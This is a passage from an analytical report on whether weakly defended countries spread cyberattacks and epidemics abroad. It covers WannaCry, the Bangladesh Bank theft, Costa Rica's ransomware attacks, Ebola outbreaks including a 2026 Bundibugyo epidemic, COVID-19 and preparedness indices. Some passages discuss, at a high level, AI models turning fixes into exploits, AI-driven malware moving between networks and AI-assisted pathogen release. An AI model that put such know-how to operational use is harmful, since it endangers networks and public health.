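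Microsoft had released a fix on March 14, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent these organisations critical alerts about it in March and April. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was free. Properly managed firewalls would also have kept the worm out. NHS Digital had already inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The trusts were trailing-edge organisations in a rich country, and WannaCry would still have infected them even if every poor country had installed Microsoft's fix.

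That evening a security researcher found that WannaCry contacted a web address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. He registered the address, which kept the worm from locking any more computers, in any country. NHS England thinks its northern and midland regions suffered most because WannaCry hit them earlier in the day.

The measured harm was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared infected hospitals with uninfected ones. Admissions to infected hospitals fell by about 6% that week, and the lost work was worth £5.9 million. Ghafur and colleagues found no change in emergency department deaths, though they call this a crude measure of harm. At least 139 people with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. The health department estimated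 the cost at about £92 million, most of it for repairing computer systems.

WannaCry's victims paid only roughly $140,000 in total, less than a dollar for each infected computer. A worm reaches many people who can't or won't pay, and it attracts the attention of many governments at once, so a gang that wants money usually does better by breaking into a few chosen networks. The attacks that spread most easily across borders may therefore come mostly from people who want destruction or who lose control of what they have made.

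### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves broke into the central bank of Bangladesh by sending its staff fraudulent emails. They reached the terminals connected to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment orders. From there they asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves, to transfer $951 million. American prosecutors attribute the theft to the same North Korean team as WannaCry.

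Bangladesh Bank had poor defences. In Reuters' *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank* (2016), an investigator says it had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to network the computers connected to SWIFT. The police accused SWIFT's technicians of making the bank more vulnerable when they connected a new system (Reuters' *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016)). SWIFT rejected the accusation.

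The New York Fed, a much stronger institution, also made mistakes. Das and Spicer of Reuters found that the first orders were in the wrong format, that most would have paid individuals, and that they looked nothing like Bangladesh Bank's usual requests. The Fed blocked four of the orders for lack of information, but hours later it approved the same four (Reuters, 2016). It paid out $101 million in total. A $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back after Deutsche Bank queried a payment to a misspelled "fundation" (The Daily Star, *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*). The other $81 million went to four accounts in false names at a bank in Manila.

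Accounts differ on what saved the rest of the money. Reuters' sources credited luck, because the Manila branch was in Jupiter Street and an oil tanker's matching name set off a sanctions check (The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*). An internal Bangladesh Bank document attributes it to missing recipient details in 30 orders worth $850 million (American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*). Both may have played a part, but neither suggests that the Fed could reliably recognise a thief using a real bank's terminal, even though some of its officials had already worried about fraudulent SWIFT orders (Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*).

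The attack on Bangladesh's badly protected central bank also caused trouble in New York and Manila, but the bank itself bore most of the loss. The thieves laundered the money through Philippine casinos, which the country's money-laundering law did not cover at the time. The Philippines later returned about $15 million, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to The Daily Observer. In 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from the Manila bank (The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025)), but a Bangladeshi court has little power over a bank in Manila.

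The greater danger to everyone else was that banks might stop trusting one another's messages. Later in 2016 SWIFT started a Customer Security Programme, which requires members to meet a list of security controls and report every year whether they do. Members can ask to see another bank's report before dealing with that bank, and SWIFT can tell a bank's regulator if the bank falls short. Since 2021 someone independent of the staff who run the controls has had to check the report. This resembles the standard of care that Varian recommends, and SWIFT can impose it because banks need to belong to its network. The programme didn't end the thefts at once, since the prosecutors list attacks on banks by the same group up to 2018.

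### Costa Rica

In April 2022 the Russia-based ransomware gang Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, stole data and disabled the systems that collected taxes and cleared goods through customs. The government refused to pay and declared a national emergency in May. At the end of that month, another attack forced the agency that runs the public hospitals to shut down its computers. DFRLab attributes both attacks to Conti, although most accounts attribute the second to another gang, Hive. Business groups put the cost of the customs failure at tens of millions of dollars a day, but these were quick estimates by people who were losing money.

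The attacks on Costa Rica did little damage abroad. Traders in other countries had to wait for goods, but the ransomware did not spread to ministries elsewhere in the region. Conti's hackers had moved through particular networks by hand, and those networks served Costa Ricans. No foreign company had to install the ministry's software on its own machines, the way companies in Ukraine had to install M.E.Doc.

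DFRLab describes two other attacks on governments that year in which the reported harm was also domestic. Both countries suffered badly because of weak defences but posed very little danger to others. In Vanuatu, ransomware froze nearly all the government's servers, shut down fire and rescue services and erased five months of court data. Albania had to switch off government systems after hackers got in through an outdated Microsoft program, although a fix had existed for two years.

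### Whose defences mattered

Cyberattacks spread from weakly defended countries when systems abroad had the same flaw or were connected to the compromised ones. Even then, the damage depended on how well people abroad had protected themselves.

| Attack | Would better defences where it began have helped? | Could people abroad have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Yes, above all at the maker of M.E.Doc | Yes, by isolating their Ukrainian offices' networks |
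| WannaCry | Hardly, because it could begin anywhere | Yes, by installing Microsoft's fix |
| Bangladesh Bank | Yes | Yes, by questioning very unusual orders |
| Costa Rica | Yes | They had little to stop |

A multinational company can reduce its risk by improving its weakest offices or by separating them from the rest. Suppose it has offices in 50 countries. In 40 of them the chance of a serious break-in is 0.1% a year, and in the other ten it is 2%. If any break-in can spread through the whole company, the chance of a company-wide attack is

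1 − 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 21% a year.

Raising the ten weak offices to the standard of the others would reduce this to about 5%. Dividing up the network so that only one break-in in ten can spread would reduce it to about 2.4%, even if the weak offices didn't improve. These numbers are invented. Separation costs money and is inconvenient, but WPP's small loss suggests that it can work. Separating its networks protects a company but does nothing for the Ukrainian office.

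These four attacks can't be used to estimate how often harm spreads from weakly defended countries. NotPetya is famous because it spread, while thousands of attacks on schools and town halls never made foreign news. None of the four needed AI, so it is unclear whether AI would create new routes for attacks to spread or only lead to more attacks along the existing ones.

### What AI changes

In a joint statement on June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that organisations have months to prepare, not years (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). They urged organisations to install fixes faster and called unsupported systems "easy targets". The statement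 contains no measurements, but Lee's Firefox experiment, in which an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks, also suggests that AI can speed up exploitation.

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. The table compares that delay with an attack that comes one day after a fix.

| Time an organisation takes to install the fix | Days exposed if the attack begins after 59 days | Days exposed if it begins after one day |
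|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 30 days | 0 | 29 |
| 90 days | 31 | 89 |
| Never | No end | No end |

If attackers exploit software flaws sooner, an office that never installs fixes is little worse off, because it was already exposed. The change matters most to organisations that used to install fixes just in time, many of which are in well-defended countries. Faster exploitation could therefore make those countries more like weakly defended ones and leave fewer places able to stop an attack from abroad.

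AI also finds flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox, and in April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Each fix reaches users all over the world. But Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding bugs is no longer the slow part. If it costs C_G to produce N reports of possible flaws and C_V to check them, and a fraction π turn out to be real, each confirmed flaw costs

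(C_G + C_V) / (N × π).

Suppose a model produces reports of software flaws for $5 each, an engineer spends $200 worth of time checking each report, and one in five is real. With these invented figures, each confirmed flaw costs $1,025. If the model were free, each confirmed flaw would still cost $1,000, and someone would still have to write, test and release the fix. Mozilla has paid staff for this, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. An attacker also has to check his findings, but he can stop when he has one that works, and he doesn't have to fix anything.

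In weakly defended countries, the most worrying software may be programs like M.E.Doc, which a government requires foreign companies to install but few outside researchers have examined. A skilled hacker would once have needed a special reason to spend weeks on a small country's tax software, but AI could do the same work cheaply. The makers of such software could use AI to find the flaws first, if they had the staff to deal with the results. This is an inference from one attack, but companies could act on it by keeping compulsory local software on separate machines.

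Many systems will stay vulnerable even after a fix exists, because unlicensed software rarely receives updates. DFRLab cites an industry estimate that 56% of software in the Middle East and Africa was unlicensed. Money may not be the main obstacle, since in the research DFRLab reviews, corruption and open markets for pirated software predicted the use of such software better than income did. Ukrainian officials told DFRLab's author that pirated and unsupported software fell from over 80% of the total in 2014 to about 20% in 2020, while the government moved its purchasing to a public online platform. This is the officials' own estimate, but it suggests that a country can become much less exposed within a few years.

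AI might also help an attack spread between systems that share no flaw. WannaCry used the same attack on every machine, so it could not infect machines where that attack did not work. The models that got through the simulated company networks chose each step based on what they found. Malware that could do this might move from a ministry to a foreign supplier and then to the supplier's other customers, using a stolen password in one place and a forgotten server in the next. It would need access to a capable model along the way, and defenders could look for traffic to the model or shut down the computers running it. If such malware became practical, an attack like the one on Costa Rica would be less likely to stay in one country.

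None of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks is known to have spread from a weakly defended country. The Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 chose its own targets, and the break-in at the North African technology authority is known only as a theft of records. The Hugging Face intrusion crossed from one company to another, but it began at OpenAI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) mentions a criminal group that, according to Google, used AI to find a software flaw, which is at most an early stage of such an attack. Investigators could easily miss an example, because a victim who finds an intruder often can't tell whether a person or a model chose the commands.

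## When an outbreak missed by weak surveillance becomes a pandemic

An infection can leave a country with any infected traveller, whereas a cyberattack needs shared software or a network connection to spread. Weak disease surveillance gives the infection more time to get out. The effect of that extra time depends on how fast the infection spreads and what happens after an infected traveller arrives.

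### The cost of late detection

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and the total doubles every five days. There will have been about 16 cases if health officials detect the outbreak on day 20, and about 1,000 if they detect it on day 50. Both delays are realistic, since *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* reports a median of 29 days from onset to detection in 16 outbreaks, with a range of 7 to 80 days.

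Suppose also that one case in 1,000 travels abroad while infectious. If there have been N cases so far, the chance that at least one of them has done so is

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

The chance of an export is about 2% on day 20 and 64% on day 50, so taking two and a half times as long to notice the outbreak makes an export about 40 times as likely.

### Whether an imported case starts an outbreak

An infected traveller may not cause an outbreak, because many infected people infect nobody. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1 and can grow when R is above 1, but while there are only a few cases, whether it grows depends heavily on chance.

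Let q be the chance that the chain of infections from one imported case ends by itself. If the traveller infects n people, all n of their chains have to end too, which has probability qⁿ. The simplest version of the model assumes that n follows a geometric distribution, in which infecting nobody is the likeliest outcome and each higher number is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Averaging qⁿ over that distribution gives

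q = 1 / (1 + R − Rq).

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/R. When R is above 1, the probability that transmission from one imported case dies out without intervention is 1/R. If R is 2.5, that probability is 40% for one imported case, but only 1% for all of five independent imported cases.

Real infections often depend more on superspreading, in which a few people infect many others and most infect nobody. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of COVID-19 transmission. Epidemiologists describe the inequality with a second number, k, which is 1 for the geometric distribution and smaller when superspreading is stronger. The equation becomes

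q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

With the paper's estimate of 0.1 for k and an R of 2.5, about 72% of infected people infect nobody, and the chance that an imported case's chain of infection dies out rises from 40% to 86%. The effect is similar for SARS. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports a 24% chance that a SARS-like infection starting from a single case survives when R is 3. A geometric distribution would give 67%.

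Superspreading therefore protects countries that receive few infected travellers, but the protection weakens as more arrive. In the simulations in *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor*, new coronavirus variants often died out by chance when they started from one infection, less often when they started from ten, and rarely when they started from 100. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) also finds that the chance of an outbreak rises rapidly with the number of introduced cases.

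The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that R is 2.5 in the countries that receive the travellers, and that those countries do nothing to reduce it.

| Day of detection | Cases so far | Chance of at least one export | Chance of a lasting outbreak abroad (k = 1) | The same with strong superspreading (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1,024 | 64% | 46% | 13% |
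| 65 | 8,192 | Over 99% | 99% | 68% |
| 80 | 65,536 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

### When the place of origin matters

The last two columns change greatly if the receiving countries isolate patients and trace contacts well enough to hold R at 0.5. Each imported case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, including itself, so the roughly 66 infected travellers who leave by day 80 would account for about 130 cases abroad. The country of origin would still suffer badly, as would any neighbours that couldn't hold R below 1, but the outbreak would stay mostly regional.

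If capable states can't hold R below 1, an outbreak will become a pandemic even if it starts in Paris. French doctors might notice it sooner than doctors in a remote district, but more of their patients would be about to board a plane. Weak surveillance at the source would therefore leave hospitals less time to prepare and delay work on a vaccine, but it wouldn't determine whether there is a pandemic.

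Surveillance at the source is decisive only between these two cases. A health service may be able to trace the contacts of 16 patients but not of 1,000, so it could contain an outbreak detected on day 20 but not one detected on day 50. Foreign governments might likewise hold R below 1 while they receive one infected traveller a week, but lose control when they receive 50 a day.

How often a missed outbreak becomes a pandemic depends on the pathogen. A disease that people pass on only when they are visibly ill is easier to contain, even after a late start, than one that spreads before symptoms appear. *Reconstruction of the transmission dynamics of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave in Thailand* finds that more than 80% of outbreaks would die out if health workers isolated every symptomatic patient within the first day of infectiousness. Few health services could keep isolating patients that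 quickly for long.

### Ebola in West Africa

In December 2013 a small child in a Guinean village caught Ebola, which spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of a sick or dead person. Researchers now think the child died on December 28. The World Health Organization did not hear of the outbreak until March 23, 2014, according to *The geography of waiting*, and by then the virus had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. The first report in Guinea listed 49 confirmed cases and 29 deaths (*Notes from the Field*). By 2016 the three countries had recorded over 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

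Seven other countries had 36 cases between them. Nigeria had 20, eight of them fatal, after a sick man flew to Lagos in July 2014, and health workers had to trace nearly 900 contacts. Mali had eight cases, the United States four, and Senegal, Spain, Britain and Italy one each. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) notes that the virus spread between people in the United States only twice, both times to health workers caring for a traveller.

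About 99.9% of the Ebola cases were in three neighbouring countries with very weak health systems. Late detection contributed to a regional disaster, but the countries that received infected travellers kept it from becoming a pandemic. This was easier because people with Ebola aren't infectious before they have symptoms. Countries didn't have to be rich to contain the virus. Nigeria did so partly with staff and methods from its polio eradication programme.

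### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

The second-largest Ebola outbreak on record began in early 2026 in Ituri, a northeastern province of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Congolese officials told the WHO about a cluster of unexplained deaths on May 5, when at least 50 people had already died (Straight Arrow's *How Congo’s latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*). A laboratory in the provincial capital, Bunia, tested for the more common Zaire species and got a negative result. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that a broader test in Kinshasa then found the virus, and sequencing identified it on May 14. When the government declared an outbreak the next day, it was tracking 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

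*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) counts 20 days from the earliest known symptoms to detection, but the outbreak probably began well before those symptoms. Mooring and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) simulated outbreaks and kept those that matched the reported deaths. If 50 people had died by May 24, the virus most likely passed from an animal to a person around February 19, 85 days before the declaration. If 200 had died, this most likely happened in late January.

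McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the outbreak from the two cases found in Uganda and the number of people who travel there. A separate estimate from the number of deaths gave a similar answer, roughly 400 to 900 cases by May 20. If the outbreak started with one person in mid-February, the number of cases had doubled every nine or ten days. A virus that doubled every five days would have reached about 130,000 cases in the 85 days before the declaration, so surveillance that is poor for Ebola would be useless for a faster infection.

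Mooring and colleagues found no sign that the virus was unusually infectious. The median R in their simulations was 2.51, so immediately isolating about 60% of patients would have brought it below 1. They attribute the danger mainly to the outbreak's size when it was confirmed. In simulations where responders isolated 70% of patients from May 24, the share of outbreaks that passed 10,000 cases within three months was 6% assuming 50 deaths by that date and 42% assuming 200.

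Uganda and the DRC then faced the same virus with very different results. Uganda declared its outbreak over on August 27 after 20 confirmed cases, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. Of the first 19 patients, 14 were infected abroad and only five in Uganda, so each case led to about 0.26 new ones. The numbers are small and Uganda may have missed some infections, but R was clearly well below 1, even though the country is poor and had no vaccine for the virus.

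In the DRC, the WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed Ebola cases and 6,082 deaths by November 29 (Infokava, *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*, 2026). The true numbers are probably higher. ECDC (2026), the EU's disease agency, cites an estimate that infections in mid-June were 3 to 10 times the reported number.

Beyond Uganda, the virus has again spread very little. Kenya has had nine cases and Nigeria one, a woman who flew to Abuja from Uganda and whose 62 contacts all completed quarantine (The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026)). By mid-November, both countries were counting down to the end of their outbreaks, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). France has also had isolated imported cases. Over 99% of confirmed cases have been in the DRC.

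Late detection can't fully explain why the DRC's outbreak is so large, because it was still growing six months after it became known. In November the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said that health workers had not listed more than 80% of new cases as contacts of earlier patients. Fighting in Ituri has repeatedly forced health workers to leave. Where they could keep working, they often succeeded. UN agencies and Africa CDC said in a joint statement that responders had brought most of the early epicentres under control (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026).

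Past outbreaks also show that a long delay need not lead to a large epidemic. The table uses the first known patient as the starting point, except for 2026, where it uses the modelled date.

| Outbreak | Time before detection | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, 1995 | 115 days | 315 |
| West Africa, 2013–2016 | About 85 days | Over 28,600 |
| Uganda, 2022 | About 6 weeks | 164 |
| DRC, 2026 | About 85 days | Over 12,300 so far |

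The 1995 Ebola outbreak went unnoticed the longest, but it ended 11 weeks after the alert, by the dates in *Outbreaks of Ebola virus disease in Africa*. Across Ebola outbreaks in general, however, *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) found that longer delays in detection go with longer and larger epidemics. Part of that association may arise because places that are slow to find an outbreak are also slow to contain it. If so, donors who paid only for faster detection would reduce the length and size of epidemics by less than the association suggests.

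### Did aid cuts delay detection?

The United States had long paid for much of the disease surveillance in eastern DRC. In 2025 it ended about 83% of the programmes run by its foreign aid agency, USAID, which it then dissolved. It left the WHO in January 2026. Its total aid to the DRC fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $431 million in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn US Public Health Cuts Are Letting Deadly Ebola Outbreak Spiral*.

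Some of the lost work was plainly relevant. USAID had helped move samples from remote places to laboratories, and once helped pay for a plane to carry them out of Ituri. In 2026 samples reached Kinshasa late, and some had degraded on the way (WXXI News, *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*, 2026). The International Rescue Committee, an aid group working in the area, says the cuts contributed to the delay. A senior State Department official denied this and told reporters that USAID had no person or programme in the region that would have detected the virus (Kent and Hansler, *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, 2026). The WHO's reasons for the delay include the unusual virus, weak local health services and ethnic conflict.

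Transport problems can explain only part of the delay. Testing began in late April, so moving samples faster would have saved at most about three weeks. Cases were doubling every ten days, so if officials had confirmed the outbreak three weeks earlier, it might have been about a quarter of the size. That would have helped a great deal, but roughly nine of the twelve weeks had passed before anyone sent a sample. During those weeks, detection depended on someone in a village or clinic becoming suspicious. Community health workers who had lost their jobs might have done so, but nobody has published data on which posts disappeared or what the workers in them used to detect.

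In *The cost of blind spots*, Mirugwe (2026) thinks the cuts probably played a part but calls the evidence circumstantial. He notes that outbreaks reported to the WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019 took a median of 8 days to detect, far less than in 2026. But Ebola has often gone unnoticed for much longer than 8 days. Matson and colleagues found that the average time to detect an outbreak had hardly changed in over 40 years, a period that includes many years of generous American aid. Slow detection therefore predates the cuts, though they may have made it worse.

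One gap that looks cheaper to close is the failure to find a cause when the first tests are negative. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) identified four earlier reports in the region of illness resembling Ebola or a similar disease. Investigators followed up on each one, but the first tests were negative and nobody publicly reported a cause. Nobody knows whether any of the four was Bundibugyo. Requiring laboratories to run a broader test after a negative result would help identify the next rare virus, regardless of who pays for the testing.

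The United States may have learned of the outbreak later because it had left the WHO. The CDC found out on May 14, nine days after the WHO heard about the unexplained deaths. WXXI News reports that the US would normally have known sooner, though the reason for the delay is unclear.

### COVID-19's first months

COVID-19 did not start in a country with weak surveillance in the usual sense. Wuhan is a large city with good hospitals and a leading virology institute, and China had a national system for reporting unexplained pneumonia. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and the WHO's office in China heard about the cluster on December 31. Local officials reprimanded doctors who warned their colleagues, and the government did not confirm until January 20 that the virus spread between people. It closed off Wuhan three days later. The harmful delay came from how officials handled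 the information, and laboratories alone would not have prevented it.

In late January, the WHO worried most that the virus would reach countries with weaker health systems. The virus went first to the countries with the most travellers from China. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, studied the 26 countries that had reported imported cases by February 20. Twenty-one were in the quarter of countries most exposed to infected air passengers from China, and only two were in the lowest category of preparedness. Poorly prepared countries may have missed some cases, but the pattern fits the export calculation's prediction.

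The virus then spread between rich countries. On February 20, doctors in northern Italy found it in a patient with no known link to China, which showed that it was already spreading there. Genetic studies later traced most of New York's first wave to Europe. The United States and most of Europe had weeks of warning but could not hold R below 1, although the United States had done so easily with Ebola. A pandemic would have been just as likely if the virus had first infected someone in Milan.

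Faster action at the source might still have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic. If cases were doubling every five days, closing Wuhan three weeks sooner would have left about 5% as many infected people to find. China brought R below 1 in Wuhan within weeks, and New Zealand and Taiwan kept the virus out for long periods. But the country that needed to act faster was China, a powerful and capable state.

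### Deliberate release

Natural outbreaks begin where people meet infected animals, often in places with poor surveillance. The argument about AI is mainly about people who use a model to make a pathogen, and they choose where to release it, so the places where Ebola has emerged are a poor guide to where such an attack would start.

Heavy international travel can offset the benefit of good surveillance. Suppose one case in 50 travels abroad from a busy hub, compared with one in 1,000 from a remote district. If both outbreaks grow at the same rate, the chance that at least one case has gone abroad reaches 64% on day 28 in the hub and on day 50 in the district. Officials in the hub would need to detect the outbreak 22 days sooner to have the same chance of catching it before it spreads abroad.

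Containment would be harder still if an attacker released the pathogen at several sites. If a health department can contain a cluster nine times out of ten, the chance that five departments all contain theirs is 59%, and for ten departments it is 35%. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that the departments would not compete for the same experts and supplies. A release that infected many people at once would also be unlikely to die out by chance, as most natural outbreaks of a superspreading disease do. Raising the least prepared country's surveillance to the standard of the others would improve these odds only if the attacker happened to choose that country.

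Real attackers may not be so calculating, and few may be able to make a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that few could do so with help from 2025 AI models. Wherever the release happened, the infection could reach countries with poor surveillance within weeks, spread there undetected, and return to places that had already stopped it.

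## Do national preparedness scores show where the weak points are?

Donors who want to strengthen the most weakly defended countries need to know which countries those are. Two systems for scoring countries' health defences existed before COVID-19, so the pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to check the scores against a real disaster.

### What the health scores measure

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then scored each country from 0 to 100. Five of the six categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients and following international norms. The sixth,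 the "risk environment", includes government effectiveness, public trust and inequality. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2.

The WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary assessment of 19 technical areas, checked by outside experts. It gives a government a baseline for measuring its own progress. The WHO did not design it for comparing countries, but politicians use it that way. Haider and colleagues averaged the scores across the 19 areas for each of the 96 countries that had taken part, and found that the averages correlated strongly with the GHS Index (r = 0.82, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one).

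Both totals can hide a serious gap, because they add up or average things that cannot replace one another. The GHS Index gives biosecurity 16.1% of the prevention category and immunisation 19.5%, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. A country with no biosecurity but perfect marks for everything else would score 83.9 out of 100 for prevention. Scoring this way follows Hirshleifer's sum rule, which would make sense here only if good vaccination made up for unsecured pathogens.

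### The dispute over COVID-19

Haider and colleagues tested whether better-prepared countries detected the virus sooner. For the 26 countries with early imported cases, they counted the days from December 31, 2019, to the first detection. The median was 26 days for the best-prepared group, 30 for the middle group and 27 for the least prepared, which included only two countries. The risk of importing the virus from China predicted the timing much better than preparedness did. It explained 63% of the variation with Nepal, an outlier, excluded and 33% with Nepal included.

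Surveillance may still have made a difference. Nobody knew when the first infected traveller had reached each country, so the count started too early for countries with few visitors from China. Such a country could seem slow at detection only because the virus arrived late.

Haider and colleagues also found that neither score significantly predicted deaths up to July 2020, but the age of the population did. Each additional percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths per million.

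By October 2020, countries with higher GHS scores tended to have more recorded COVID-19 deaths per person (r = 0.35). Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, wrote that the United States and Britain, the two top scorers, had done "spectacularly badly". Vietnam, which ranked 50th with a score of 49.1, had had very few deaths. Baum and colleagues blamed the mismatch on ten factors the index left out, including political leadership, social security and geography. They also noted that a country can have a capacity and not use it. The United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept the CDC from applying their knowledge.

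Some of these judgements came too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for longer and saw the relation between GHS scores and COVID-19 deaths per person reverse:

| Date | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares such countries to a castle that looks well defended until someone attacks it in force. He also found that national income per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) about as well as the GHS Index did (−0.71 for income, −0.69 for the index), so a donor might have learned as much from a table of incomes.

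In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) studied 85 countries and concluded that the apparent link between high Global Health Security Index scores and worse COVID-19 outcomes was largely an artefact. High-scoring countries had older populations and earlier epidemics, while poorer countries had more excess deaths that were not attributed to COVID-19.

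The largest correction for both problems came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. For each of 183 countries they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ),

where uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. A ratio of 1 means that the country lost as many people as it would have at American death rates.

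Suppose two countries of a million people each had 2,450 excess deaths, but 5% of people were over 65 in one and 20% in the other. If the American rate were 50 deaths per 100,000 for younger people and 1,500 for those over 65, the expected deaths would be 1,225 in the younger country and 3,400 in the older one. The ratios of excess deaths to expected deaths would be 2.0 and 0.72, so the younger country did much worse, although a plain death rate would show no difference.

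With this correction, the correlation between GHS scores and deaths went from a non-significant +0.11 to −0.39. Among countries with the same income level, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. The United States remained an exception, with 62 countries having lower ratios, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*.

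This finding is not conclusive. The team included people from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, and the result depends on one set of excess death estimates, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the relation disappeared. All three sets depend partly on models in the places where the answer matters most, because many poor countries register few of their deaths.

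Later work narrowed the finding to places that aren't islands. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other jurisdictions, controlling for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Among the islands, the score made no difference. The islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders.

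A more basic doubt is that the index may mainly distinguish rich countries from poorer ones. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 59 countries with complete monthly death records, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 but not from 2022 to 2024. Even the early relation mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. But the sample contained few very poor countries, and a modest effect is hard to detect among a few dozen similar countries.

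Detection is the part of the index that matters most to the weakest-link argument, and the evidence on whether detection scores track deaths is mixed. In the 183-country study, scores for real-time surveillance were barely correlated with deaths (r = −0.12), while scores for government effectiveness were strongly correlated with them (r = −0.60). But Jang and colleagues found that early detection and the risk environment were the only two categories significantly related to excess deaths in 2021.

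Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that much of this dispute misses the purpose of the scores. Laboratories and trained staff are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, and the scores are meant to show which of them a country lacks. Governments can hold one another to a promise to build a laboratory, but not to a promise to have good leaders. This argument convincingly defends the JEE as a checklist for a health ministry. It is less helpful to a donor choosing between countries, who needs to know whether a lower score means more danger.

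### Why missing data makes weak countries look safe

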